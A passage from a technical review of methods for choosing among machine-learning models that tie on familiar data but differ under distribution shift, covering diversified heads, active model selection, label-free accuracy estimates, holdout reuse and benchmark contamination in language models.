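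The researchers therefore added a second penalty on the squared distance between each gradient and its projection onto the directions in which real pictures vary. They learned these directions from unlabelled pictures, ideally of the kinds expected in the target setting. With both penalties, eight models were enough to reach an average of 76.2 per cent. Training each model further without the penalties, on only the pixels it relied on most, raised the average to 84.8 per cent, close to the 85.5 per cent that models reached when trained on data from the test sources.

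In an experiment on Camelyon17, the shared part of an existing network was kept fixed and only new final layers were trained. With ordinary training, different seeds gave almost identical accuracy at the test hospital, averaging 68.4 per cent. The best of 12 final layers trained to differ averaged 74.6 per cent with perpendicular gradients alone and 81.6 per cent with both conditions. The useful features were therefore already in the network, but ordinary training of the final layer didn't use them.

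These figures assume oracle selection, and the best model at the validation hospital was usually not the best at the test hospital. The researchers suggest that a small labelled sample would be enough to choose a model. Accuracy on 1 per cent of the test images (fewer than 1,000) had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest.

Neither approach is clearly better. DivDis with four heads averaged 73.5 per cent on the collages, well below 84.8, but it did better on Camelyon17, where it trained the whole network. Lee and colleagues argue that comparing gradients becomes harder as pictures get larger. When they doubled the width and height of the collages, an earlier Teney method, which lacked the second penalty, found only the handwritten digit.

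### Choosing among ready-made models

Many developers download finished models instead of training their own. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) proposes an active model selection method, CODA, for choosing among such models. The developer runs every candidate on one pool of unlabelled target inputs, and CODA selects which input a person should label next.

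CODA describes each model by a table of probabilities, with a row for each true class and a column for each answer. A mistake on one camel therefore counts as evidence about the model's answers on other camels. Before anyone has labelled anything, CODA adds up all the models' predicted probabilities for each input, treats the class with the highest total as a provisional label, and rates the models against these labels. From the tables and their uncertainty, it calculates Pₖ, the probability that model k is the most accurate. The remaining uncertainty about the choice is the entropy

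H = −Σ Pₖ ln Pₖ.

With two models, H is 0.69 when each is equally likely to be the best and 0.33 when the probabilities are 90 and 10 per cent. For each unlabelled input, CODA calculates what H would become after each possible label and averages the results, weighted by the estimated probability of each label. It then selects the input whose label is expected to reduce H the most. If only two poor models disagree on an input, labelling it would change H very little, so CODA would not select it, however strongly those two disagree.

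Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks with over 3,500 models in total. It found a model within 1 percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels on more than half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 on more than 80 per cent. Earlier methods often needed several hundred or several thousand labels. CODA outperformed all competing methods on 18 tasks, and Kay and colleagues report that it needed over 70 per cent fewer labels than the previous best method.

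The results varied a lot between tasks. The table shows how far the currently chosen model fell short of the best one, in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the first 100 labels.

| Task | Labelling at random | CODA |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW, satellite images | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | 1.4 | 3.2 |
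| MNLI, language inference | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| QQP, matching questions | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| CoLA, grammatical sentences | 3.7 | 22.3 |

CODA was the best method on five of the eight language tasks in the benchmark but failed badly on CoLA, where it eventually selected a model that gave the same answer to every sentence. Kay and colleagues attribute the failures on CoLA and CivilComments to very unequal class sizes combined with models biased towards one class.

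The provisional labels create another risk for tied models. If nine of ten candidates classify by background, the provisional label for a cow on a beach will be "camel". CODA will then start out favouring those nine, and the true labels it collects will have to overcome that bias. The benchmark's candidate pools also included models saved at many stages of training, so CODA may have needed fewer labels partly because it could quickly reject poor models.

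### Whether to spend labels on choosing or on training

A developer with a few labelled target examples could also train on them. Choosing between two heads takes one yes-or-no decision, while retraining even the last layer of a large network means setting thousands of weights. So choosing should work better with very few labels, and training should overtake it once there are enough.

Last-layer retraining works best when the network has already learned the right feature. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds pictures in which the background always matched the bird. It got 38.4 per cent right in its worst group on ordinary test pictures, but 94 per cent when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had learned to recognize birds but gave too much weight to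 the background. They propose keeping the features and retraining the last layer on a small labelled set in which the shortcut does not hold.

This did not work when a perfect shortcut was much simpler than the right feature, as in pictures that pair a digit with a car or a truck. Kirichenko and colleagues could not recover the vehicle well from the features their network had learned. On a similar task, DivDis got over 75 per cent right, probably because it changes the features as well as the heads. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

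A compromise is to keep all the heads but weight them differently. *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (Lee, Williams and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called HyRe. It usually trains 100 heads on one network and keeps them different by adding the output of a fixed random network to each. Head k gets a weight proportional to exp(−eₖ), where eₖ is its number of mistakes on the labelled target examples. Each additional mistake divides a head's weight by about 2.7, so a head with two mistakes counts about 55 times as much as one with six.

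On Camelyon17, HyRe did better than fine-tuning the network when both had 4 or 8 target labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of labels rose towards 32. On four other WILDS datasets, reweighting changed the results by no more than a tenth of a point. The researchers suspect that no combination of the heads gave the right answers there.

HyRe's main purpose is to adapt reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. RewardBench tests whether such models can pick the better answer in each pair, using 27 sets of pairs. A model with 2 billion weights got 88.4 per cent right before the researchers added the heads, and 87.1 per cent with all heads weighted equally. HyRe scored 86.5 per cent with one label from each set, 88.5 per cent with five and 89.7 per cent with ten. The first few labels therefore only made up for the accuracy lost by adding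 the heads. A model with 8 billion weights improved from 94.0 to 95.0 per cent with ten labels from each set.

Giving nearly all the weight to one head was less effective. On part of RewardBench, a rule that did this scored 92.9 per cent with either 1 or 20 labels, while HyRe rose from 92.7 per cent with 1 label to 93.7 per cent with 20. With so few labels, several heads often make almost the same number of mistakes, so picking a single winner depends largely on luck.

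Fine-tuning on large training sets had a much stronger effect. A reward model fine-tuned on judgements of harmlessness agreed with people on 73.3 per cent of those judgements, compared with 57.7 per cent for HyRe. But its agreement on helpfulness fell to 32.1 per cent, compared with 64.2 per cent for HyRe. Reweighting can only combine what the heads have already learned, which limits how much it can raise or lower agreement.

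Developers can also put the labelled examples into a language model's prompt. On a RewardBench set about questions a model should refuse, ten examples raised the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, from 44.4 to 64.7 per cent. Ten labels raised HyRe's score from 58.6 to 71.3 per cent, a smaller gain but a higher final score.

### Moving the coin

The same choice arises with agents, which learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, so agents earned the same reward whether they learned to get the coin or to run to the end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. This happened with several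 random seeds, so retraining and picking the best agent would have been little help.

Changing the training data did help. Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, moving the coin in a different share of the levels for each. With no coins moved, agents often missed the coin and ran to the end. Moving it in 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced this, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level also collected coins placed anywhere else. But in a maze game where Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in one corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

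Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used one human choice instead of new rewards in the game *CoinRun*. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared the training levels with unrewarded recordings from 50 new levels and produced two guesses about what earned the reward: reaching the end or getting the coin. A person saw a picture of each guess and picked the coin. The agent then trained on new levels, using the chosen guess as its reward.

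This agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of test levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for an ordinary agent and 55.5 per cent for simply moving right. An agent that pursued the average of the two guesses, without any human choice, got it in 65.4 per cent. So about half of the improvement over the ordinary agent came from producing the two guesses and training on the new levels, rather than from the human choice. Langosco and colleagues usually trained on 100,000 levels, so moving the coin in 2 per cent of them would take 2,000 rewarded levels, far more feedback than one human choice. But the two teams measured success differently, so their results do not show which method produces the better agent.

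## Choosing without labels from the new setting

The methods in the previous section all need labeled inputs from the target setting. A developer could reasonably doubt that labeling is worth the trouble, because on many datasets the models that do best on familiar data also do best on data from new settings.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and accuracy on data from another source on the vertical axis.

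Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2, so a rise from 84 to 97.7 per cent covers the same distance on the axis as a rise from 50 to 84. On an ordinary scale, the trend would bend as accuracies approached 100 per cent.

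The points often lay close to a straight line on the probit scale. The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Other data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | newly collected photographs of the same classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | the same photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | newly collected photographs of the same classes | 219 | 0.996 |
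| FMoW | satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | new cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Training for longer, adding data or changing the hyperparameters moved models along the line but not away from it. If this were true everywhere, a developer could pick the model with the best in-distribution score and ignore the target setting.

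### Why the line does not settle a tie

Tied models have the same horizontal position, so the line predicts the same out-of-distribution accuracy for all of them. They can differ only in how far they lie above or below the line, and an R² calculated over models of very different quality is weak evidence about those distances.

Suppose R² is 0.98 over a large collection of models, and a developer's candidates have in-distribution scores spread only a twentieth as widely. If we set the variance of out-of-distribution accuracy in the collection to 1, the line accounts for 0.98 of it and leaves 0.02. Among the candidates, the line accounts for only 0.98/20², or 0.00245, and still leaves 0.02. R² falls to 0.00245/0.02245, or about 0.11.

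The scatter around a tight line is small, though, so choosing the best of the tied models gains little. If out-of-distribution accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the probit scale, an R² of 0.98 leaves a scatter of 0.5 × √0.02, or 0.07. At around 70 per cent accuracy, that is 2.5 percentage points, part of which is sampling noise. The best of ten tied models would be at most about 4 points better than the average one. The objection to collecting labels is therefore largely right for a target setting like the newly collected ImageNet photographs.

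The method fails when accuracy in the new setting does not follow a linear trend with accuracy in the original one. On Camelyon17, models with 95 per cent accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (equivalent to guessing) to 95 per cent at the test hospital. The differences remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. The trend was also weak for CIFAR-10 pictures with added random noise, although it was strong for pictures with fog. This difference would be hard to guess in advance.

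### When better scores go with worse results elsewhere

The line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy in the new setting can slope downwards, as a calculation with Colored MNIST shows. Suppose a model follows colour on a share q of the digits, chosen at random, and shape on the rest. Colour agrees with the label in 85 per cent of training examples on average and in 10 per cent of test examples, while shape agrees in 75 per cent of both. The model's accuracy is then 75 + 10q per cent in-distribution and 75 − 65q per cent on the test data, so each point gained in-distribution comes with a loss of 6.5 points on the test data.

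Colored MNIST is artificial, but Teney, Oh and colleagues found downward trends in several real datasets too (*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, 2022). They point out that selecting models by in-distribution performance in such cases will necessarily miss the best ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to reverse the trend (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024).

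Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the popular benchmarks are unsuited to detecting shortcuts. A benchmark can show the benefit of avoiding a shortcut only if the shortcut fails badly enough in the test data to hurt the models that use it. They derive conditions under which this happens, and under those conditions in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks do show one. By this argument, the measured trends still hold, but they are poor evidence about a target setting where a shortcut fails.

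Even when accuracy on the whole target set rises with in-distribution accuracy, the trend can also reverse on some of the examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model got right. Their procedure, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a given size on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy. They then measured the correlation on models not used in the search.

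On the wildlife pictures of Terra Incognita, the correlation was 0.89 over the whole target set but −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 pictures. On chest X-rays, it was 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 X-rays. For each dataset, the next table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Target examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
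| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so the reversed subsets are not just the hardest examples. The reversal was weaker but still present when one family of networks was used to find the subsets and another to measure the correlation.

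The subset sizes in the table probably exaggerate how common the reversal is. Adding examples that every model gets right hardly changes a correlation, so a large subset can consist mostly of such examples, plus a minority on which better models do worse. Some of that minority may be mislabelled, since a better model is more likely to contradict a wrong label. It is also hard to say what the subsets contain. In the X-ray subset, a category of lung-lining conditions made up 68 per cent of the examples, only modestly more than its 61 per cent share of the full set.

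A developer who cares only about average accuracy in the target setting can ignore a reversed subset, because the model with the best in-distribution score is still likely to be the best on average. The subset matters to someone who needs the model to work for particular patients. OODSelect cannot find those patients without labels, because it starts from a record of which target examples each model got right.

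### Agreement between models

Researchers have also tried to estimate each candidate's accuracy in the target setting from unlabelled inputs. One approach uses how often models agree. Suppose that among pictures which 80 per cent of a group of models label "cow", 80 per cent really are cows. A randomly chosen model is then wrong about such a picture with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent. Two randomly chosen models disagree with the same probability. If the group is calibrated like this on all inputs, the disagreement rate equals the average error rate, and researchers can measure it without labels.

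That kind of calibration often breaks down on unfamiliar data, so *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the agreement between pairs of neural networks instead. When accuracy follows a line, this agreement usually follows a line with nearly the same slope and intercept. A developer can find the agreement line without target labels and then use it to predict accuracy.

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90 per cent of familiar inputs and 70 per cent of target inputs, and another pair agrees on 95 and 80 per cent. On the probit scale these are the points (1.28, 0.52) and (1.64, 0.84), which lie on a line with slope 0.87 and intercept −0.59. A model with 93 per cent accuracy on familiar data has a probit value of 1.48. The line gives 0.87 × 1.48 − 0.59, or about 0.7, which corresponds to 76 per cent accuracy in the target setting. In practice a developer would fit the line to many pairs. Widely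 scattered points would suggest that accuracy doesn't follow a line either.

But this calculation would give the same prediction for a second model with 93 per cent accuracy, so it cannot break a tie. Scoring each model by its agreement with the others would separate tied models, but it would favour the majority even when the majority relies on a shortcut. CODA's provisional labels have the same problem.

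### Confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) can give tied models different scores. A classifier usually outputs a probability for each possible answer, and its confidence is the highest of these. The developer sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-out familiar examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The share of target inputs above the same threshold then estimates the model's target accuracy.

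Suppose a model's accuracy on the held-out examples is 95 per cent, and its confidence exceeds 0.62 on 95 per cent of them. If its confidence exceeds 0.62 on 3,900 of 5,000 unlabelled target inputs, its estimated accuracy there is 78 per cent. If it exceeded 0.62 on only 3,500, the estimate would be 70 per cent.

The estimate is good only if the model becomes less confident where it makes more mistakes, and a shortcut can prevent this. Both cow classifiers label every held-out photograph correctly, so each one's threshold is just below its lowest confidence on those photographs. The background classifier is as confident on beaches as on deserts, so if the target setting consists of cows on beaches, its estimated accuracy is 100 per cent and its real accuracy is 0. The other classifier may be less confident when a cow is in unusual surroundings. If its confidence falls below the threshold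 on a tenth of the pictures, its estimated accuracy is 90 per cent even though it labels them all correctly, and the developer picks the wrong model.

### How well such estimates rank models

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these estimates in *ODP-Bench*, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. They compared each estimate with the models' real accuracy using rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and −1 for a reversed one. The table shows results for ATC and the agreement method, and how many of the ten estimates had a correlation above 0.7.

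| Target data | ATC | Agreement | Estimates above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| FMoW, later satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Terra Incognita, new cameras | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
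| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert, ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The estimates did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used. They did badly on the last three datasets, where the target is a single group for which a shortcut fails. In CelebA, for example, most blond people in the training pictures are women, and models trained in the usual way confidently classify blond men as not blond.

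The last three rows come from only 30 models each, so correlations between about −0.4 and 0.4 could be due to chance. A single group is also an unusually narrow target. To test whether this caused the failures, Yu and colleagues ranked models on one PACS category at a time, where there was no strong shortcut. The five estimates they tried had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79, which supports their view that the shortcuts were the cause.

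The developer would also have to know which estimate to trust. The difference between a model's average confidence on target and familiar data ranked models well on Waterbirds (correlation 0.83) but nearly backwards on CheXpert (−0.75). A measure of how clearly the classes separate in a model's features ranked them well on CheXpert (0.78) but had a correlation of −0.85 on CivilComments.

An estimate can have a high correlation over all the models and still poorly rank the best ones, which are the ones a developer wants to compare. In one NICO++ experiment, ATC had a correlation of 0.95 over all the models but only 0.46 among the ten it ranked highest. On a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, another estimate had a correlation of 0.42 overall but 0.93 among its top models. These are only two cases with few models in the top group, so they show only that the overall correlation can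 be much higher or lower than the correlation among the top models.

### Re-weighting familiar examples

Another approach is the re-weighting mentioned earlier, which counts familiar examples more if they resemble target inputs. If q(x) and p(x) are the probabilities of input x in the target setting and the training distribution, each held-out example gets an importance weight of q(x)/p(x). Multiplying by p(x) and summing gives

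Σ p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × error on x = Σ q(x) × error on x,

which is the error rate in the target setting.

Suppose 1 per cent of familiar pictures and half of target pictures show an animal on the "wrong" background. Each of these exceptions among the familiar pictures gets a weight of 0.5/0.01, or 50. A classifier that relies on the background and misclassifies only the exceptions has an ordinary error rate of 1 per cent and a weighted error rate of 50 per cent. A classifier that relies on the animal and misclassifies 2 per cent of both the exceptions and the other pictures has an error rate of 2 per cent either way. Weighting therefore changes the choice from the background classifier to the animal classifier.

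The estimate becomes erratic when exceptions are rare. In this example, 10,000 held-out pictures would include about 100 exceptions. If exceptions made up only 0.01 per cent of familiar pictures, there would be about one, and it would carry a weight of 5,000. If there were none, no weighting could help, as in the impossibility results described earlier.

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced Deep Embedded Validation, a method meant to make the weights more stable. Unsupervised domain adaptation means training on labelled familiar data together with unlabelled target inputs, often to make a network's features similar for both. Deep Embedded Validation calculates the weights from each candidate's features instead of the raw pictures, using a small classifier trained to tell familiar examples from target ones. If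 there are equally many of each and the classifier gives an example an 80 per cent chance of being from the target, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A further correction reduces the noise by using the fact that the weights should average 1. You, Wang and colleagues report that models chosen this way performed nearly as well as those chosen with target labels.

Computing the weights from a candidate's features makes extreme weights less likely, but it can hide the failure the developer is looking for. Suppose the features record only whether the ground is green or beige. A cow on a beach then has the same features as a camel in a desert, so the familiar examples seem to cover the target. Every familiar beige picture shows a camel, so the weighted error is 0 whatever the weights, even though the candidate mistakes the cow for a camel. The calculation requires examples with the same features to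 have the same chance of each label in both settings, which isn't true when the features record only a shortcut.

Later evidence is less favourable to label-free selection. Kay and colleagues cite several studies that found such methods unreliable, and some of the scores correlated poorly or even negatively with target accuracy. They also note that domain adaptation methods are supposed to need no target labels but often depend on labelled validation data to choose their settings. CODA's provisional labels, which need no human labelling, matched or beat the best label-free methods on 20 of the 26 tasks.

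### Looking inside the model

A developer who has no inputs from the new setting, even unlabeled ones, can still examine the candidate models themselves. Yang and Park did this with their 278 language models, few of which did well on questions combining the two groups of cities. Before any fine-tuning, they gave each model 2,500 questions from the new task and recorded its internal state at the equals sign, just before the answer. They fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts the correct angle from a weighted sum of the numbers in that state. They scored each model by the correlation between the probe's angles and the correct ones on questions of the familiar kind that were not used for fitting.

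The 27 models with the highest probe scores included 7 of the 15 good ones, while a random choice of 27 would include one or two. Choosing by probe score therefore does better than chance, but 20 of the 27 were not good, and 8 good models were left out. Choosing by pretraining loss yielded 2 good models, but the probe's advantage over it is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the difference in the share of good models runs from −4 to 41 percentage points.

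To use the probe, a developer must know the eventual task, have questions of the familiar kind with correct answers, and know where in the model to look and what form the answer might take there. Mixed questions aren't needed. More general measurements were of little use. For example, how well the cities' true coordinates could be read from a model's internal map had almost no relation to its later accuracy, even when the formula for reading them was fitted to one group of cities and tested on the other.

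A stronger signal came from fine-tuning the models with a penalty on changes to the layer that held this map. With ordinary fine-tuning, models with a poor map could still learn the familiar questions by altering it. With the penalty, accuracy on those questions ranged from 10 to 86 per cent. When a model that generalized to mixed questions was compared with one that did not, the first scored higher on familiar questions about 95 per cent of the time. This works because the cities stay where they are, so the new task doesn't require a different map. If a task did require one, the test could wrongly reject good models. So far, the evidence for this test comes from a single artificial world.

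### What takes the place of the labels

Each of these methods replaces target labels with an assumption.

| Method | What the developer has to assume | Can it separate tied models? |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | Better models on familiar data are better in the target setting | No |
| Agreement line | Agreement and accuracy change in the same way between settings | No |
| Thresholded confidence | Confidence falls where mistakes become more common | Yes |
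| Importance weights | Familiar data cover the target, and the same features imply the same labels | Yes |
| Linear probe | An answer that is easy to read off on familiar questions will generalize | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty | The new task needs no change to what the model already represents | Yes |

Nobody can confirm these assumptions from familiar data alone, but a few dozen labelled target inputs would reveal a serious failure. Discarding the lowest-ranked candidates with a label-free estimate, then using labels only to compare the rest, saves work when the estimate is roughly right. On Waterbirds, however, one of the ten estimates had a rank correlation of −0.96 with real accuracy, so using it to shorten the list would have discarded the best models first. That estimate assumes that the mix of classes stays about the same, but the target group contained only waterbirds.

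## Keeping the held-out data unused

A developer who has used labelled target inputs to choose a model will usually also want to know how accurate it is. The chosen model's score on those inputs is too high on average, because the developer picked the model for scoring well on them.

### How lucky the winner is

Suppose 50 candidates are each right on 80 per cent of target inputs, and a developer tests them all on 300 labelled ones. Each score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/300), or 2.3 percentage points. If the candidates make their mistakes independently, the highest score is on average 2.25 standard errors above the true value. The winner would therefore score about 85 per cent, 5 points above its true accuracy. On 300 new inputs, it would average 80 per cent.

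The candidates are equally good, so choosing the winner does no harm, but relying on its inflated score can. A developer might use the winner for a job that requires 83 per cent accuracy, or prefer it to another team's only model, which really is right 83 per cent of the time.

Real candidates do not make independent mistakes. They tend to fail on the same hard inputs, which lower all the scores together and so don't help anyone win. If u is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two candidates is right, the winner of 50 looks better than it is by about

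2.25 × √(u/2n),

where n is the number of labelled inputs. Independent mistakes give u = 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 and an excess of 5.2 points. If u is only 0.1, the excess is 2.9 points. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of pictures on average. Independent mistakes would have given 62 per cent. By the formula, that much similarity reduces the excess by more than a third.

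Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to measure how much tuning on the test set inflates reported accuracy. In each run they tried 30 random configurations, then compared the test score of the configuration that did best on the test set with that of the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a small set of sentence pairs. The ranking of the eight network designs on each task hardly changed. They conclude that tuning on the test set is fairly harmless if researchers report it openly and tune all the models they compare in the same way.

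This is less reassuring for tied models. In 48 per cent of the CIFAR-10 runs there was no excess, nearly always because the same configuration performed best on both sets. That happens easily when one configuration really is better than the rest, which is not the case with tied candidates.

### When new models depend on earlier scores

Fregonara and colleagues also chose their configurations at random, whereas developers usually use each score to adjust the next model, which can make the excess much larger. Mania and colleagues explain that the largest error in the scores is on the order of √(ln k/n) for k models fixed in advance, but can reach the order of √(k/n) if each model can depend on earlier scores. Going from 50 models to 5,000 multiplies the first quantity by about 1.5 and the second by 10.

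In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues used random data to demonstrate the danger of reusing held-out data. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 per cent. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, took the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 per cent on the held-out data.

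The size of this error can be calculated from the selection rule. The analyst kept only attributes whose held-out correlation was at least one standard error (0.01) from zero, and their average distance from zero is about 0.015. Adding up 500 such attributes gives a signal of about 7.6 against noise of √500, or 22.4. The ratio is 0.34, and a standard bell curve has 63 per cent of its area below that point.

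Popular image benchmarks have remained useful despite heavy reuse of their test sets. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on one test set of 50,000 examples, yet the best models still did well on newly collected data. The paper argues that having many classes helps limit overfitting, since learning that one answer is wrong then reveals little about which answer is right.

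### Fitting the new source instead of the task

Repeatedly choosing models by their results on one out-of-distribution set produces a model suited to that set's source. Testing the model on new examples from the same source will not expose this problem, although it will show whether the model was merely lucky on the old examples.

If a developer keeps adjusting the cow classifier until it does well on photographs from one beach, the classifier may learn to label wet sand "cow" and dry sand "camel". It will then do well on any number of new photographs from that beach but still fail on a cow in snow.

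In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much test accuracy a developer can gain by choosing a model on the test domain, which is called oracle selection. DomainNet and NICO++ have six domains each. For each dataset, they divided the domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy oracle selection added compared with in-distribution validation. The last column shows the gain when the developer has to pick one configuration for all three test domains.

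| Test domains | Chosen for each domain separately | Chosen for all three together |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.10 |

The gain includes both luck and a real advantage in the test domain, although Yu and colleagues call all of it possible leakage of test information. NICO++ has about 15,000 pictures per domain, so a score has a standard error of less than 0.4 points. Even with 20 configurations making independent mistakes, luck would raise the winner's score by only about 0.7 points, well below the gain of 1.26. The smaller gains in the last column suggest that some of the real advantage did not extend to the other domains, but averaging over more pictures also reduces the effect of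 luck.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to choose a model using one set of labelled examples and test it on another. A developer who splits 300 labelled examples in half gets a fair estimate, but its standard error rises from 2.3 to 3.3 points and the choice becomes less reliable too. The estimate stays fair only if the developer doesn't change the model after seeing it.

Splitting the data from one source doesn't guard against a model that has become tuned to that source. The developer must reserve several out-of-distribution sets, each from a different source, and treat a set as validation data once its result has influenced the model. This requires a lot of labeling, and none of the sets can be used for training while they are in reserve.

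Another remedy is to limit how often anyone may use the test data. For oracle selection in DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 queries per training method, one for each configuration. They note that this cap can make results too pessimistic because it leaves fewer configurations to choose from. It also does little to reduce the effect of luck. In the example with 300 inputs, scoring 20 candidates instead of 50 lowers the winner's excess only from 5.2 to 4.3 points. The cap mainly helps by preventing a long series of adjustments based on earlier scores.

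Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which allows many more queries by giving less information in each answer. The developer can use the training data freely but has no direct access to the held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The developer submits a model, and the program calculates its accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
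3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

In step 2 the developer learns only that the two accuracies are close. In step 3 the noise hides the effect of any single held-out example, so the developer can't gradually fit the model to the peculiarities of the sample. In the coin-flip experiment, a version with a threshold of 4 points prevented the overfitting, but its answers could be off by up to 4 points.

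The mathematical guarantee requires about 51 million held-out examples, according to the paper's formula, for 50 models, a budget of 10, and answers within 5 points of the truth with 95 per cent probability. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment and say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

Most models do worse on data from a new setting than on their training data, so almost every query would use up some of the budget. The proof allows other reference values in place of the training accuracy, so the developer could compare against a second labelled sample from the new setting, but would have to collect more labels.

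### Language models that may have seen the test

All these remedies assume that the tester knows which data the model has not seen. Large language models learn from much of the public web, and their developers rarely publish the training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a test is out-of-distribution, or even whether the model trained on the test questions (known as contamination). *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new tests to code repositories, forums and other datasets, which makes them hard to keep out of later training data.

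*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found direct evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of some public base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, one model reproduced a spelling mistake in the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average score over 20 tests, counting every question it had reproduced as wrong.

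| Model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Score with reproduced questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
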